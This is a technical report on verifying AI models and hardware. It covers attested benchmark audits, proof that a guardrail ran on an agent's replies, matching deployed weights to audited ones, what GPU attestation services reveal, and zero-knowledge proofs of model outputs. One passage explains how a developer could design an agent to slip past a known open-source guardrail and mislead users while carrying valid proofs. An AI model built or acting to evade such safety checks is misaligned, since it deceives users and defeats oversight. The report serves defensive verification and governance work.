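The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for a plain CPU without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. GPUs with confidential mode avoid most of this extra cost. PAL\*M tested the 16-bit version of the same Llama model on all 57 MMLU subjects in under nine minutes, so cost is no longer a strong objection to certified tests of models that fit on one GPU.

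### Proving that a safety filter ran

Some developers of AI agents, which are models that plan tasks and use software tools, say that a guardrail checks what the agent does. Users normally can't tell whether the guardrail is switched on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles all the agent's messages. The hardware measures the wrapper when it starts. The developer then loads the agent, which stays private and unmeasured. For each reply *r* to a message *x*, the hardware signs the wrapper's hash together with H(*x*, *r*). The user can check the wrapper's hash against the published code to confirm that this guardrail ran before this reply went out.

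The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deployed as a chatbot on Telegram. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though still only 19 cents. The researchers also simulated 210 attacks by altering the guardrail code, the signed document or the reply, and verification caught all of them.

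Jin and colleagues warn against reading or advertising the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. A financial news agent built this way could mislead its users while attaching a valid proof to every message. A flaw in the wrapper might let the agent bypass the guardrail altogether, so they suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not executable code.

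Their experiments also called Llama Guard through an outside company's interface, so the proof covers the code that made the call but not the model's weights. A user has to trust the company about the weights unless the guardrail model also runs inside a TEE.

### From a signed score to a real property

A bad test gives a bad score even if the signature is valid. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for language models that help to assess grant applications. The attestation would show applicants that the declared model and scoring rules processed their unaltered submission, but not that the assessment was fair or correct. Small choices in the test code can also change a score considerably. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model would have scored six points higher on MMLU if they had left out answers that their software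 couldn't parse.

The available solution is to have someone competent inspect the test. Duddu and colleagues let trusted outside bodies sign certificates stating that a test set is suitable, or that a particular enclave program may certify a particular property. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions beforehand. The code and questions stay secret, so the public sees only their hashes and has to rely on the regulator's judgement of their quality.

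A developer might also run the test several times and publish the best score. The compressed Llama model's MMLU score ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across three set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. Repeated attempts could gain a developer a few points. For single replies, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire, which limits how long a developer has to pick a favourable run. For tests, the agreed program could fix the source of randomness, so that running it again would give nearly the same score.

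The developer may have known the questions in advance. MMLU is public, so even a valid certificate for a high MMLU score doesn't show whether the model learned the answers during training. Schnabl and colleagues' encrypted tests avoid this problem if the auditor writes fresh questions. In PAL\*M's protocol, the prover's machine saves the inputs to disk, so an auditor with secret questions would have to add encryption. For a public test, an agreed program could in principle search the hidden training data for the test questions and certify that it found none. The verifier would also need a signed result showing that the model was trained on that data and nothing else.

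### The tested model and the deployed model

Model providers have a financial reason to serve something cheaper than the model they advertise. In an audit by Gao and colleagues, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define service integrity partly by how close a service's outputs are to those of the model the customer contracted for. If *S* is the service and *M*\* is that model, then for every input *x* in the customer's workload,

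*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures the distance between the two distributions of outputs and ε is the largest difference the customer will accept.

Customers can test this from outside only to a limited extent. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the probabilities a model assigns to each token can reveal even a quantized copy, but the auditor needs a copy of the right model for comparison. Auditors can rarely get one when the weights are secret. Tests that use only the text are easier to fool, because a provider can substitute a cheaper model for a random share of requests. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that some tests also mistake a legitimate change in deployment for a substitution.

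Attestation allows a direct comparison between the audited model and the one in service, because the same weights give the same hash. The example below uses Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, with invented values and hashes shortened to four characters.

| Signed result | Program | Inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | a41f | Weights 7c1e, test 93b0 | Score of 71.2% |
| Reply to a user | d208 | Weights 7c1e, message 5e77 | Reply e90c, audit score of 71.2% |

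1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test, and the regulator publishes its hash, 93b0. The hashes of the audit program (a41f) and the serving program (d208) are public too, along with their source code.
2. The audit enclave starts and signs a quote containing a fresh public key. The developer and the auditor check the quote, then use the key to send the weights and the test in encrypted form.
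3. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and signs the first row of the table. It publishes this in a transparency log, a public record that makes later changes detectable.
4. A second enclave, which will serve users, downloads the audit result. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash isn't 7c1e.
5. A user sends an encrypted message and receives a reply with the second row of the table.

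The user's software checks the signatures, compares the two programs and the test with their published hashes, and confirms that 7c1e appears in both rows. It also checks that 5e77 and e90c match the message and the reply. The user now knows that the reply came from the model that scored 71.2%, without having seen the weights or the test.

Under Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, a developer can compress a model before the audit, certify the link between the two versions, and deploy the original. The protocol treats the audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation, but the 7.5-point gap between their two versions on MMLU suggests that this is risky. Auditing the exact weights that users will get is a better option now that Asad and Grunseid have run models across eight GPUs in confidential mode.

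A model with identical weights can still behave differently if its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling settings or tools change. The enclaves therefore have to hash these as well, and the verifier has to compare them with the ones used in the audit. PAL\*M already does this for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

The provider also has to take part. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers on their own could not adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a provider. A large customer could insist on attestation in a contract, and a regulator could require it by law, but an ordinary user can only choose a provider that offers it.

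### Changes after loading

The hashes in a signed result identify the program and weights as they were when loaded. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, notes that an attacker could later corrupt the weights in memory without changing the hashes. The attacker would need a flaw in the software inside the TEE, but researchers have found such flaws in widely used machine-learning libraries, including the code that loads model files. The risk is greater when the prover is the suspect, because the prover supplies the model file and could design it to exploit such a flaw.

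*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a partial remedy from the team behind PAL\*M. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program so that jumps to addresses chosen while running, and most writes to memory, first pass through a small monitor. When a user requests an operation, the monitor checks that only that operation's code writes to the output, and it clears a flag if anything else does. The signed report ties the flags to the input and the output, and the verifier rejects the output if any flag is clear.

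So far EVOLVE works only for small classifiers on CPUs, the largest of which is 29 megabytes. With EVOLVE, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The monitor can't see what a GPU writes to its own memory. It also needs the program to run without an ordinary operating system kernel, but NVIDIA's driver requires one.

For language models, verifiers therefore still depend on the inspected program having no flaw the prover can exploit. Schnabl and colleagues reduce this risk by running the test and the model in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave, so that neither can tamper with the measurements. The agreed program could also accept weights only in a simple file format that holds numbers and no executable code.

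## What vendor-run attestation services learn about a device

Checking a signed report from a GPU normally requires help from the company that made it. If that company is NVIDIA, it learns from these checks that a particular chip was running at a particular time. It doesn't learn the weights, training data or prompts, because the GPU's report covers only hardware, drivers and firmware. A company that rents a few GPUs may not mind, but a government that has agreed to let a rival verify its data centres probably would mind if the checks also gave an American chipmaker a daily list of the working chips in them.

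### One request, step by step

NVIDIA runs three services for these checks. The Remote Attestation Service compares a GPU's evidence with the expected values and signs the result. The reference-value service publishes the expected values. The certificate-status service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which web browsers have also used to check websites' certificates.

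In the example below, a developer rents a server with an Intel CPU and eight NVIDIA GPUs, and asks Intel's service to check them all together.

| Step | Information involved | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software in the virtual machine collects the CPU quote and eight GPU reports | Reports, certificates and nonces | The virtual machine |
| 2. The software sends them to Intel | The same, plus the sender's internet address | Intel |
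| 3. Intel forwards the GPU evidence | GPU reports, certificates, nonce and, if the customer has one, an access key | NVIDIA |
| 4. NVIDIA looks up the expected values | Driver and firmware versions | NVIDIA |
| 5. NVIDIA checks that the certificates are still valid | Certificate serial numbers | NVIDIA |
| 6. The signed token goes back to the developer | Results, versions and a permanent identifier for each GPU | NVIDIA, Intel, the developer and anyone the developer shows it to |

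Since Intel makes the call in step 3, NVIDIA probably sees the address of Intel's server, not the developer's. The access key could still identify the customer. Intel strongly recommends including one for serious use, because without one NVIDIA may limit requests and doesn't guarantee that the service will be available.

Intel sees more than NVIDIA does because it also receives the CPU quote, whose measurements identify the software in the virtual machine. Anyone can recognise a published program by hashing it and looking for a match, though nobody can work out a secret program from its hash. Intel could therefore recognise an openly available model if the developer's software puts the model's hash into the quote.

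A developer can also send the GPU evidence straight to NVIDIA, which then sees the developer's own IP address. According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the attestation service, the company collects "IP addresses and information about your GPU", including "device certificates that uniquely identify your GPU". It uses the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It deletes the data once it no longer needs them for those purposes, but the notice sets no time limit. NVIDIA runs the service inside an attested enclave, which protects the check from tampering but doesn't stop the company from collecting the data.

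NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the reference-value service carries the same notice, although that service needs much less information. The IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that a query specifies only a product and a version, such as a driver release for the GH100 chip, so thousands of customers may request the same file. A request to the certificate-status service reveals more. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows that it contains the serial number of one certificate, and because each GPU has its own certificate, that number in effect identifies the GPU.

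### What a series of checks reveals

A vendor can build up a history of a device from its permanent identifier and the address and time of each check. Suppose a GPU passes a check every morning from a data centre in Oregon, always in one request with the same seven other GPUs. The checks then stop for three weeks and resume from an address in Malaysia, in a request with seven different GPUs. NVIDIA could conclude that somebody had taken the GPU out of one server, shipped it abroad and installed it in another. If NVIDIA also keeps the identifiers of the chips it sold to each customer, it could tell whether the first buyer still seems to have the GPU.

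The record also gives the vendor some information about how customers use their GPUs. A developer typically has a GPU checked before releasing a decryption key to a new virtual machine, so a burst of checks suggests that the developer is starting many new jobs. Driver versions show how quickly a customer installs updates. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, 2026) point out that an attacker can also use a list of firmware and software versions to choose which known flaws to try.

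Such a history has large gaps. The address belongs to whoever sends the request, which may be a proxy or a verifier in another country. A GPU that never runs in confidential mode may never appear. The record would be most complete for customers who follow the rules, and a smuggler could stay out of it by not requesting a check. NVIDIA's stated purposes don't include tracking chips, but the data would allow some tracking. A government with power over the company could order it to hand over the data.

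### Three places to run the check

Customers can reduce what NVIDIA learns by doing more of the verification themselves. In the hybrid arrangement, described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the customer's own software compares the measurements but still uses NVIDIA's reference-value and certificate-status services. The third arrangement, a product called Trust Outpost, runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the data from both services. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it suits sites that have no internet connection or must keep their data in one country. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

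| | NVIDIA's attestation service | Hybrid | Local check with stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What NVIDIA receives | Full GPU evidence, identifiers, sender's address | Versions, certificate serial numbers, sender's address | Requests to refresh the stored data |
| When | At every check | At every check, unless the customer stores the answers | At every refresh |
| NVIDIA sees whether the GPU passed | Yes | No | No |
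| Age of revocation data | Current | Current, or as old as the stored answer | As old as the last refresh |
| If NVIDIA's servers fail | No result | No result without stored answers | Works until the stored data are too old |

The hybrid arrangement hides the measurements and the result from NVIDIA, but the certificate check still gives NVIDIA an identifier, an address and a time. To avoid leaving a history with NVIDIA, a customer has to change how the software checks for revocation.

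Customers could limit what NVIDIA learns by reusing answers. NVIDIA's verifier normally includes a nonce in each certificate query, which forces the server to produce a new answer. NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0*, from February 2025, lets customers switch this nonce off and choose different addresses for the two services. In NVIDIA's sample, an answer is valid for one day. A customer could query once a day for each GPU and reuse the answer for that day's checks, so NVIDIA would see which GPUs the customer has but not how often it checks them. Several customers could also send their queries through a shared proxy, which would hide who owns which GPU.

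A revocation list reveals even less. The verifier downloads the serial numbers of all revoked certificates and searches them locally for the GPU's, so its request doesn't identify the device. The IETF's example certificate, which NVIDIA uses to sign reference values for a network card, includes the address of such a list. Similarly, a verifier could download every reference-value file so that NVIDIA can't tell which version the customer runs.

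Stored data goes out of date, which matters most when somebody has stolen a key. If a site imports a new revocation list every 30 days, and NVIDIA revokes a key the day after an import, the stolen key will keep working there for 29 days. A site without an internet connection would need somebody to carry in new data every day to match the one-day limit in NVIDIA's sample answer. A prover that runs its own store could also withhold an update. It can't forge a new answer, because NVIDIA signs and dates each one, but the verifier has to decide how old an answer it will accept.

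Old firmware matches the file of reference values for its own version, so a match shows that the firmware is genuine but not that it is current. A verifier that uses a stored copy of these files has to set a minimum version and raise it when NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw.

The vendor service avoids most of these difficulties, but it makes every check depend on NVIDIA's servers. Intel advises customers to have their software retry, and warns that the nonce can expire during a long delay. NVIDIA also gains some power over its customers. If it revokes a certificate or stops answering, the GPU still works in ordinary mode, but a developer that releases decryption keys only after a successful check can no longer load its model.

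NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks the company's own service as the most secure of the three. This makes sense if the main danger is tampering with the customer's computers, because the service runs the check elsewhere, but it doesn't make sense as a ranking of privacy. The comparison table in NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists local checking as having "zero network dependencies after setup" but also rates its network dependence as medium. The medium rating is right for the hybrid arrangement, which fails if it can't reach the certificate-status service.

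For governance, local verification has to run on the verifier's computers, because a prover could alter checking software on its own server so that every GPU passes. If the prover sends the signed evidence to a regulator, and the regulator checks it on its own computers with stored NVIDIA data, neither NVIDIA nor the prover can decide the result. The regulator still sees the identity of every GPU.

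### Signing as one chip among many

Chip designers worried about this kind of tracking in personal computers long before anyone proposed to verify AI data centres. Most personal computers would eventually contain a TPM, the security chip that records what a machine loads. If every TPM signed with its own certified key, websites could compare signatures and follow a person from one site to another.

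The first solution was a privacy certificate authority. The TPM proved its identity to this trusted third party, which then issued a certificate for a new key without naming the TPM. Websites received only the new key. But the authority knew which TPM had each key, so it could identify a user by comparing records with a website. The authority also had to be online whenever a TPM needed a new certificate.

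Direct anonymous attestation removed the need for this third party. It lets a TPM prove that it has a credential from its manufacturer without showing the credential. According to *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, included it in version 1.2, and manufacturers have put it into millions of chips. Intel then developed its own version, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which added a better way to revoke stolen keys.

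EPID is a type of group signature. One public key matches many secret keys, so a verifier can tell that some member of the group signed a message but not which member. Intel put a million CPUs of the same type into each group.

Brickell and Li (2009), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, explain how it works. Each chip chooses a secret number *f*. The manufacturer issues a credential for *f* without seeing it, so even the manufacturer has no list of the chips' secrets. To sign a message, the chip picks a number *B*, called the base, and calculates

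*K* = *B*^*f*

in a mathematical group where it is easy to compute powers but impractical to work backwards from *B* and *K* to *f*. The signature includes *B*, *K* and a zero-knowledge proof that the chip has a valid credential for the same *f* that it used to calculate *K*.

To see how the two modes differ, suppose that *f* is 7 and the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. A base of 2 gives *K* = 13, because 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13, and a base of 3 gives *K* = 2. Anyone could link the pairs (2, 13) and (3, 2) to the same chip by trying every possible *f*, but nobody knows a practical way to link such pairs when the numbers are hundreds of bits long.

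In random-base mode, the chip picks a new base each time, so a verifier can't link two signatures. In name-base mode, the chip calculates the base from the verifier's name:

*B* = H(name).

The same chip then always gives the same verifier the same *K*, which works as a pseudonym. A verifier with a different name gets a different *K*, so the two verifiers can't match their records, and neither can tell from the pseudonym which physical chip signed.

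Anonymity makes a stolen key harder to revoke because there is no device certificate to cancel. Brickell and Li describe two methods. In one, the manufacturer adds the stolen secret *f*′ to a list if somebody publishes it. A verifier who receives a signature calculates *B*^*f*′ for each secret on the list and rejects the signature if any result equals *K*. In the example above, a verifier with 7 on its list would calculate 13 from the base 2 and reject the chip.

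The other method works when the manufacturer knows that a signature came from a stolen key but doesn't know the key. It puts the pair (*B*′, *K*′) from that signature on a second list. Every chip that signs a message then has to prove, without revealing *f*, that

*K* = *B*^*f* and *K*′ ≠ *B*′^*f*.

An honest chip can prove this, but the thief can't. The chip has to give a separate proof for each pair on the list, so signing takes longer as the list grows. Neither method catches a thief who never uses the key, but an unused key does no harm.

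The scheme still requires some trust in the manufacturer. Camenisch and colleagues found that one proposed repair to the TPM 2.0 standard would have let a malicious chip hide information in a supposedly random part of its signature. The chip could have leaked its identity, or even its secret key, without the computer detecting it. Their design prevents this, and the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes by the time they published it.

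Group signatures also can't hide anything outside the signature. If a data centre's chips belong to a group of a million chips around the world, but all their reports come from one internet address, the verifier knows roughly where they are. An unusual firmware version also narrows down which chips could have sent a report.

### Back to individual certificates

Intel no longer offers this kind of anonymity for its enclaves. According to Intel, its third-generation Xeon server chips already supported only ECDSA attestation. Intel closed the EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025, explaining that many products that used EPID were no longer supported and that newer ones worked only with ECDSA. With ECDSA, each machine has its own certificate, so a verifier can link reports from the same machine.

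Privacy for owners of single machines matters less in a data centre, where the customer often wants to know exactly which machines it is using. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* recommends ECDSA-based attestation to organisations that want to make their own attestation decisions, run networks without internet access, or need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted".

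Switching from EPID to ECDSA had one advantage for privacy. Customers relied on Intel's online service to check EPID quotes, so Intel saw every check, even though it couldn't tell which CPU had signed. With ECDSA, a customer can download certificates and revocation lists from Intel and check quotes itself. Intel no longer has to know about each check, but the customer now learns which machine signed.

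An AMD CPU normally signs attestations with a key that it derives from its own secret and its firmware's patch level, as the IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) explains. A verifier needs the matching certificate to check the signature. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* shows that a request to AMD's key server for this certificate includes the chip's hardware identifier, so AMD can see which chip somebody wants to check. AMD needn't see every check, because the verifier can reuse the certificate until the firmware changes.

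The operator of an AMD machine can also mask the chip identifier, so that the report contains a zero instead. Masking alone does little to hide the chip's identity, because the chip still signs the report with a key unique to it. But AMD also offers a key that the chip derives from a secret AMD shares with a cloud provider. If the operator uses this key and masks the identifier, a verifier should learn which cloud the machine belongs to but not which machine it is. This protects a cloud provider from customers who try to map its data centres. It would also help a prover hide how many chips it has, so a regulator that wants to count them would have to require unmasked reports signed with each chip's own key.

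### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 NVIDIA also announced software that would combine attestation with continuous monitoring, letting data-centre operators follow the condition of all their GPUs on one dashboard. Installing it would be optional, and it would only read data, not change how a GPU works. NVIDIA added that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

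The announcement came as the press was reporting another use for the software. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported on 10 December that NVIDIA had built a way to estimate where its chips were. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explains that the optional feature uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measures delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers. It would be about as precise as internet-based location services and come first to Blackwell chips. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, NVIDIA said the software would monitor the "health, integrity, and inventory" of GPUs, but didn't formally confirm that it could locate them.

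The finished product, NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's launch announcement describes a small program, called an agent, that runs on each server and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud. The data cover utilisation, memory bandwidth, power, temperature, errors and the links between GPUs. Operators can group their servers by physical site or cloud region. The announcement doesn't mention estimating location from signal delay.

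Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent also collects signed evidence from each GPU and sends it to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, though it can also monitor Hopper chips.

NVIDIA therefore receives much more data from a Fleet Intelligence customer than from one that only uses attestation. Attestation shows that a chip exists and is genuine, while the additional Fleet Intelligence data show how heavily it is used from hour to hour. NVIDIA also plans to gather anonymous fault data from all its customers to help predict failures.

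An operator can check what data the agent collects and sends out by reading its open-source code and writing sample output to a local disk. The operator can't tell from the code or the output how long NVIDIA keeps the data or who else sees them.

NVIDIA's denial of hardware tracking is consistent with all this if it means that the chips don't report on themselves without extra software. The secret key in a GPU's fuses doesn't send anything, but it lets the agent prove which GPU it is running on. The agent could also help a regulator, since it already collects each chip's identity, condition and activity in one place. But an operator can decline to install it, or can remove it later, so it gives little protection against smuggling unless a law or sales contract requires it.

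### When a verifier needs to recognise a chip

A regulator must be able to link reports from the same device to count chips. Otherwise, it can't tell whether 10,000 valid reports came from 10,000 chips or from 100 chips that each reported 100 times. It also can't spot a clone, meaning a second machine that uses a stolen key to pose as the original. Linked reports may expose a clone if the same chip appears to be running in two cities at once.

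Brickell and Li give a commercial example of the same problem. A server that supplies films gives each genuine device one key to decrypt them. If the server can't link requests, a thief with one stolen device key can collect any number of film keys, and revoking one film key leaves the rest in use. Name-base mode solves this by letting the server link requests from the same device. Other companies still can't link the device to their own records.

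Name-base mode would suit a regulator well because the regulator could count chips and catch some clones without learning serial numbers. Two governments that inspected the same company couldn't match their records by *K*. If the regulator used a new name each month, it could count that month's chips but not track a chip from one month to the next. An owner could still understate its total by leaving out some chips, as in any voluntary reporting system.

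Each NVIDIA GPU signs with its own key, so such a scheme would probably need new firmware or new chips. EPID also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break, so a scheme meant to last would need a group signature built on different mathematics.

A permanent identifier does the most harm when the report's recipient doesn't need it. A user who wants to confirm that a chatbot runs inside a TEE doesn't need the GPU's serial number, but the standard token from NVIDIA's service includes it. A competitor who collected enough reports with serial numbers could estimate how many GPUs the company uses to serve its model and when it adds more.

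The standard for these tokens acknowledges the problem. Lundblade and colleagues warn that a permanent device identifier is usually not privacy-preserving, and suggest three ways to use one anyway. The device's user can give explicit permission, perhaps in a licence agreement. Only one relying party can receive the identifier. Or the device can first confirm who the relying party is and then calculate a separate identifier for it, for example

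*u*ᵣ = H(*r*, *u*),

where *r* identifies the relying party and *u* is the permanent identifier. Two relying parties would then see different numbers for the same chip. This is simpler than EPID but weaker. NVIDIA, or anyone else with a list of permanent identifiers, could calculate *u*ᵣ for every chip on the list and find the one that matches.

Less obvious parts of a token can identify a device too. Lundblade and colleagues mention the boot seed, a random value that stays the same until the device restarts, so anyone who sees it twice can link the two reports. A nonce can also identify a customer if whoever chose it used the customer's account name. The standard recommends deriving nonces from a good source of randomness.

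In a May 2026 draft that the IETF had not adopted as a standard, Ounsworth and Tschofenig consider a verifier or relying party that demands attestation in order to extract information. Earlier work mostly assumed that a device wants to prove something to an honest verifier. They warn that designers easily overlook identifiers such as certificate serial numbers and the public keys that manufacturers install at the factory. A derived identifier does not hide which device is attesting if a device certificate with a unique serial number travels in the same message. Facts that look harmless individually, such as the list of a server's parts and the hashes of its customised software, can also form a fingerprint when combined.

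The draft would give each device a list of trusted verifiers and the kinds of facts each may request. The device would encrypt sensitive evidence so that only the chosen verifier could read it, even if the relying party delivered the message. The verifier would then disclose as little as possible to the relying party. It might confirm that a server meets an agreed standard without listing its software, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its firmware is no older than a certain version. If the relying party needs an identifier, the verifier would supply one made for that party alone or one that soon expires.

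In an agreement between two states, both sides could appoint such a verifier and give it stored copies of NVIDIA's data. NVIDIA would see only that somebody had downloaded updates, and each government would receive pass results and pseudonyms. But the verifier would still see every identifier. Ounsworth and Tschofenig concede that no framework can generally avoid this, because a verifier needs detailed evidence to do its job. Encryption can't stop the verifier from keeping what it has read, so the agreement would also have to limit how long it may store the records and let both sides audit its logs.

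## Zero-knowledge proofs about a model's outputs and test scores

With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier doesn't have to trust chipmakers, as it does with attested hardware. The developer runs the model on any machine and hands over a file, which the verifier checks by calculation alone. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a case in which investigators send prompts to a model to find out whether it produces illegal text. The developer could doctor the answers, and the investigators can't inspect the weights, which are a trade secret. Requiring a proof with each answer would show that it came from the model the developer had committed to.

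### Four properties

A proof concerns a public statement *x* and a secret *w*, which cryptographers call the witness. For a test score, *w* contains the weights and the intermediate numbers, and *x* contains everything else. The two sides agree on a rule for which pairs (*x*, *w*) are valid. Here a pair is valid if the committed weights give that score on that test.

*zkLLMPoT* requires four properties. Three are common to all zero-knowledge proofs: completeness (honest provers succeed), soundness (dishonest provers with realistic computing power almost always fail) and zero knowledge (the verifier learns only that the statement is true). Cryptographers prove zero knowledge by showing that somebody without *w* could have written a fake record of the exchange that looks just like a real one, so the verifier can learn nothing more from a real record. The fourth property, succinctness, means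 that the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the original calculation. Without it, an auditor might need as many GPUs as the developer.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a prover claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

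The verifier can check the result without repeating the whole multiplication. It picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *r* = (1, 2), then *Br* = (17, 23), and *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (63, 143), so the verifier accepts. If the prover had changed the 50 in *C* to 51, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the verifier would reject the claim. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the usual method of multiplying the matrices.

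A prover who knew *r* in advance could cheat, for example by changing 43 to 45 and 50 to 49, which leaves *Cr* at (63, 143). So the verifier must pick *r* at random after the prover has fixed *C*. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. In *zkLLMPoT*, *p* is about 2²⁵⁵.

This check alone hides nothing, because the verifier needs all three matrices, and in a language model *B* would contain the secret weights. The verifier also has to read every entry, which for a large model means billions of numbers.

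### Adding secrecy and scale

The prover can keep the matrices secret by committing to them. Proof systems use polynomial commitments for this, because checking an ordinary hash commitment requires the prover to reveal all the data. The prover turns each matrix into a polynomial whose values at certain points are the matrix's entries. It commits to the polynomial and can later prove the polynomial's value at any other point without revealing the rest.

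*zkLLMPoT* commits to a row of numbers *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ by calculating

*c* = *m*₁*g*₁ + … + *m*ₙ*g*ₙ + ρ*h*,

where *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ and *h* are public points on an elliptic curve and ρ is a secret random number. Finding a different row with the same *c* would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. As in a hash commitment, the random term stops an auditor from confirming a guess, which would be easier here because rounded weights take only a limited range of values.

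The verifier avoids reading every entry by using the sumcheck protocol, which lets it check a long sum without adding up the terms. The protocol applies here because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. For example, the 50 in *C* is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8.

1. The prover writes the row (3, 4) as 3 + *X* and the column (6, 8) as 6 + 2*X*. Setting *X* to 0 gives the first number of each pair, and setting it to 1 gives the second.
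2. The prover sends the product, *g*(*X*) = 18 + 12*X* + 2*X*². The verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 128.
4. The prover opens its two commitments at 5, which gives 8 and 16. Since 8 × 16 = 128, the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed 51 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13*X* + 2*X*². This polynomial passes step 2, but at *X* = 5 it equals 133 instead of 128. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so checking at a random choice among 2²⁵⁵ numbers almost certainly reveals that the claim is false.

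Each round halves the number of terms, so the longest sumcheck in *zkLLMPoT*, which covers about 8 million terms, takes 23 rounds. A false sum has less than a 2⁻²⁴⁸ chance of passing. The verifier checks one random combination of all the entries of *C* rather than each entry separately, much as the simpler check does with *r*.

The exchange above leaks information because the prover calculates 18, 12 and 2 from hidden numbers. A real system masks each polynomial with random values that still let the verifier do its checks. The prover can also replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. This produces a single file that anyone can check later.

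### Turning a transformer into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but a model's weights are fractions. The usual solution is to multiply every number by a fixed scale and round. With a scale of 16, 1.3125 becomes 21 and 2.25 becomes 36. Their product is 756, which the program has to divide by 16 to return to the original scale. Proof systems have no built-in division with rounding, as Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*. The prover therefore supplies a quotient of 47 and a remainder of 4, and the proof checks that 756 = 47 × 16 + 4 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. The result is 47/16, or 2.9375, slightly below the exact product of 2.953125.

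Sumchecks cover the matrix products in a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. But transformers also use functions that additions and multiplications can't easily express. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and normalisation divides numbers by their typical size. For these, the two sides share a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every hidden input–output pair appears in it. The check relies on the identity

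Σ 1/(β + *s*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(β + *t*ⱼ),

where the *s*ᵢ are the hidden values, the *t*ⱼ are the table entries and *m*ⱼ counts how often entry *j* occurs among the hidden values. If the hidden values are 2, 3 and 2 and the table contains 1, 2 and 3, the counts are 0, 2 and 1, and both sides equal 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3). If a hidden value were 5, no choice of counts would make the two sides agree except at a few values of β. The verifier picks β at random, and the sumcheck protocol can check both sums.

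Softmax requires exponentials over such a wide range that a single table would be enormous, so Sun and colleagues split each number into digits. To find exp(−3.47) (e to the power −3.47), a prover could look up exp(−3), exp(−0.4) and exp(−0.07) in three tables of ten entries and multiply the results, instead of using one table of a thousand entries. The prover also shifts the scores in each row by a secret amount that makes the exponentials add up to one. The proof only has to show that the total is right, not how the prover found this amount.

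*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to division and square roots. The prover computes the answer in the ordinary way, and the proof only checks it. For instance, *s* is the square root of *x*, rounded down, if *s*² ≤ *x* < (*s* + 1)². Older methods that reproduced the whole calculation needed hundreds or thousands of equations per operation.
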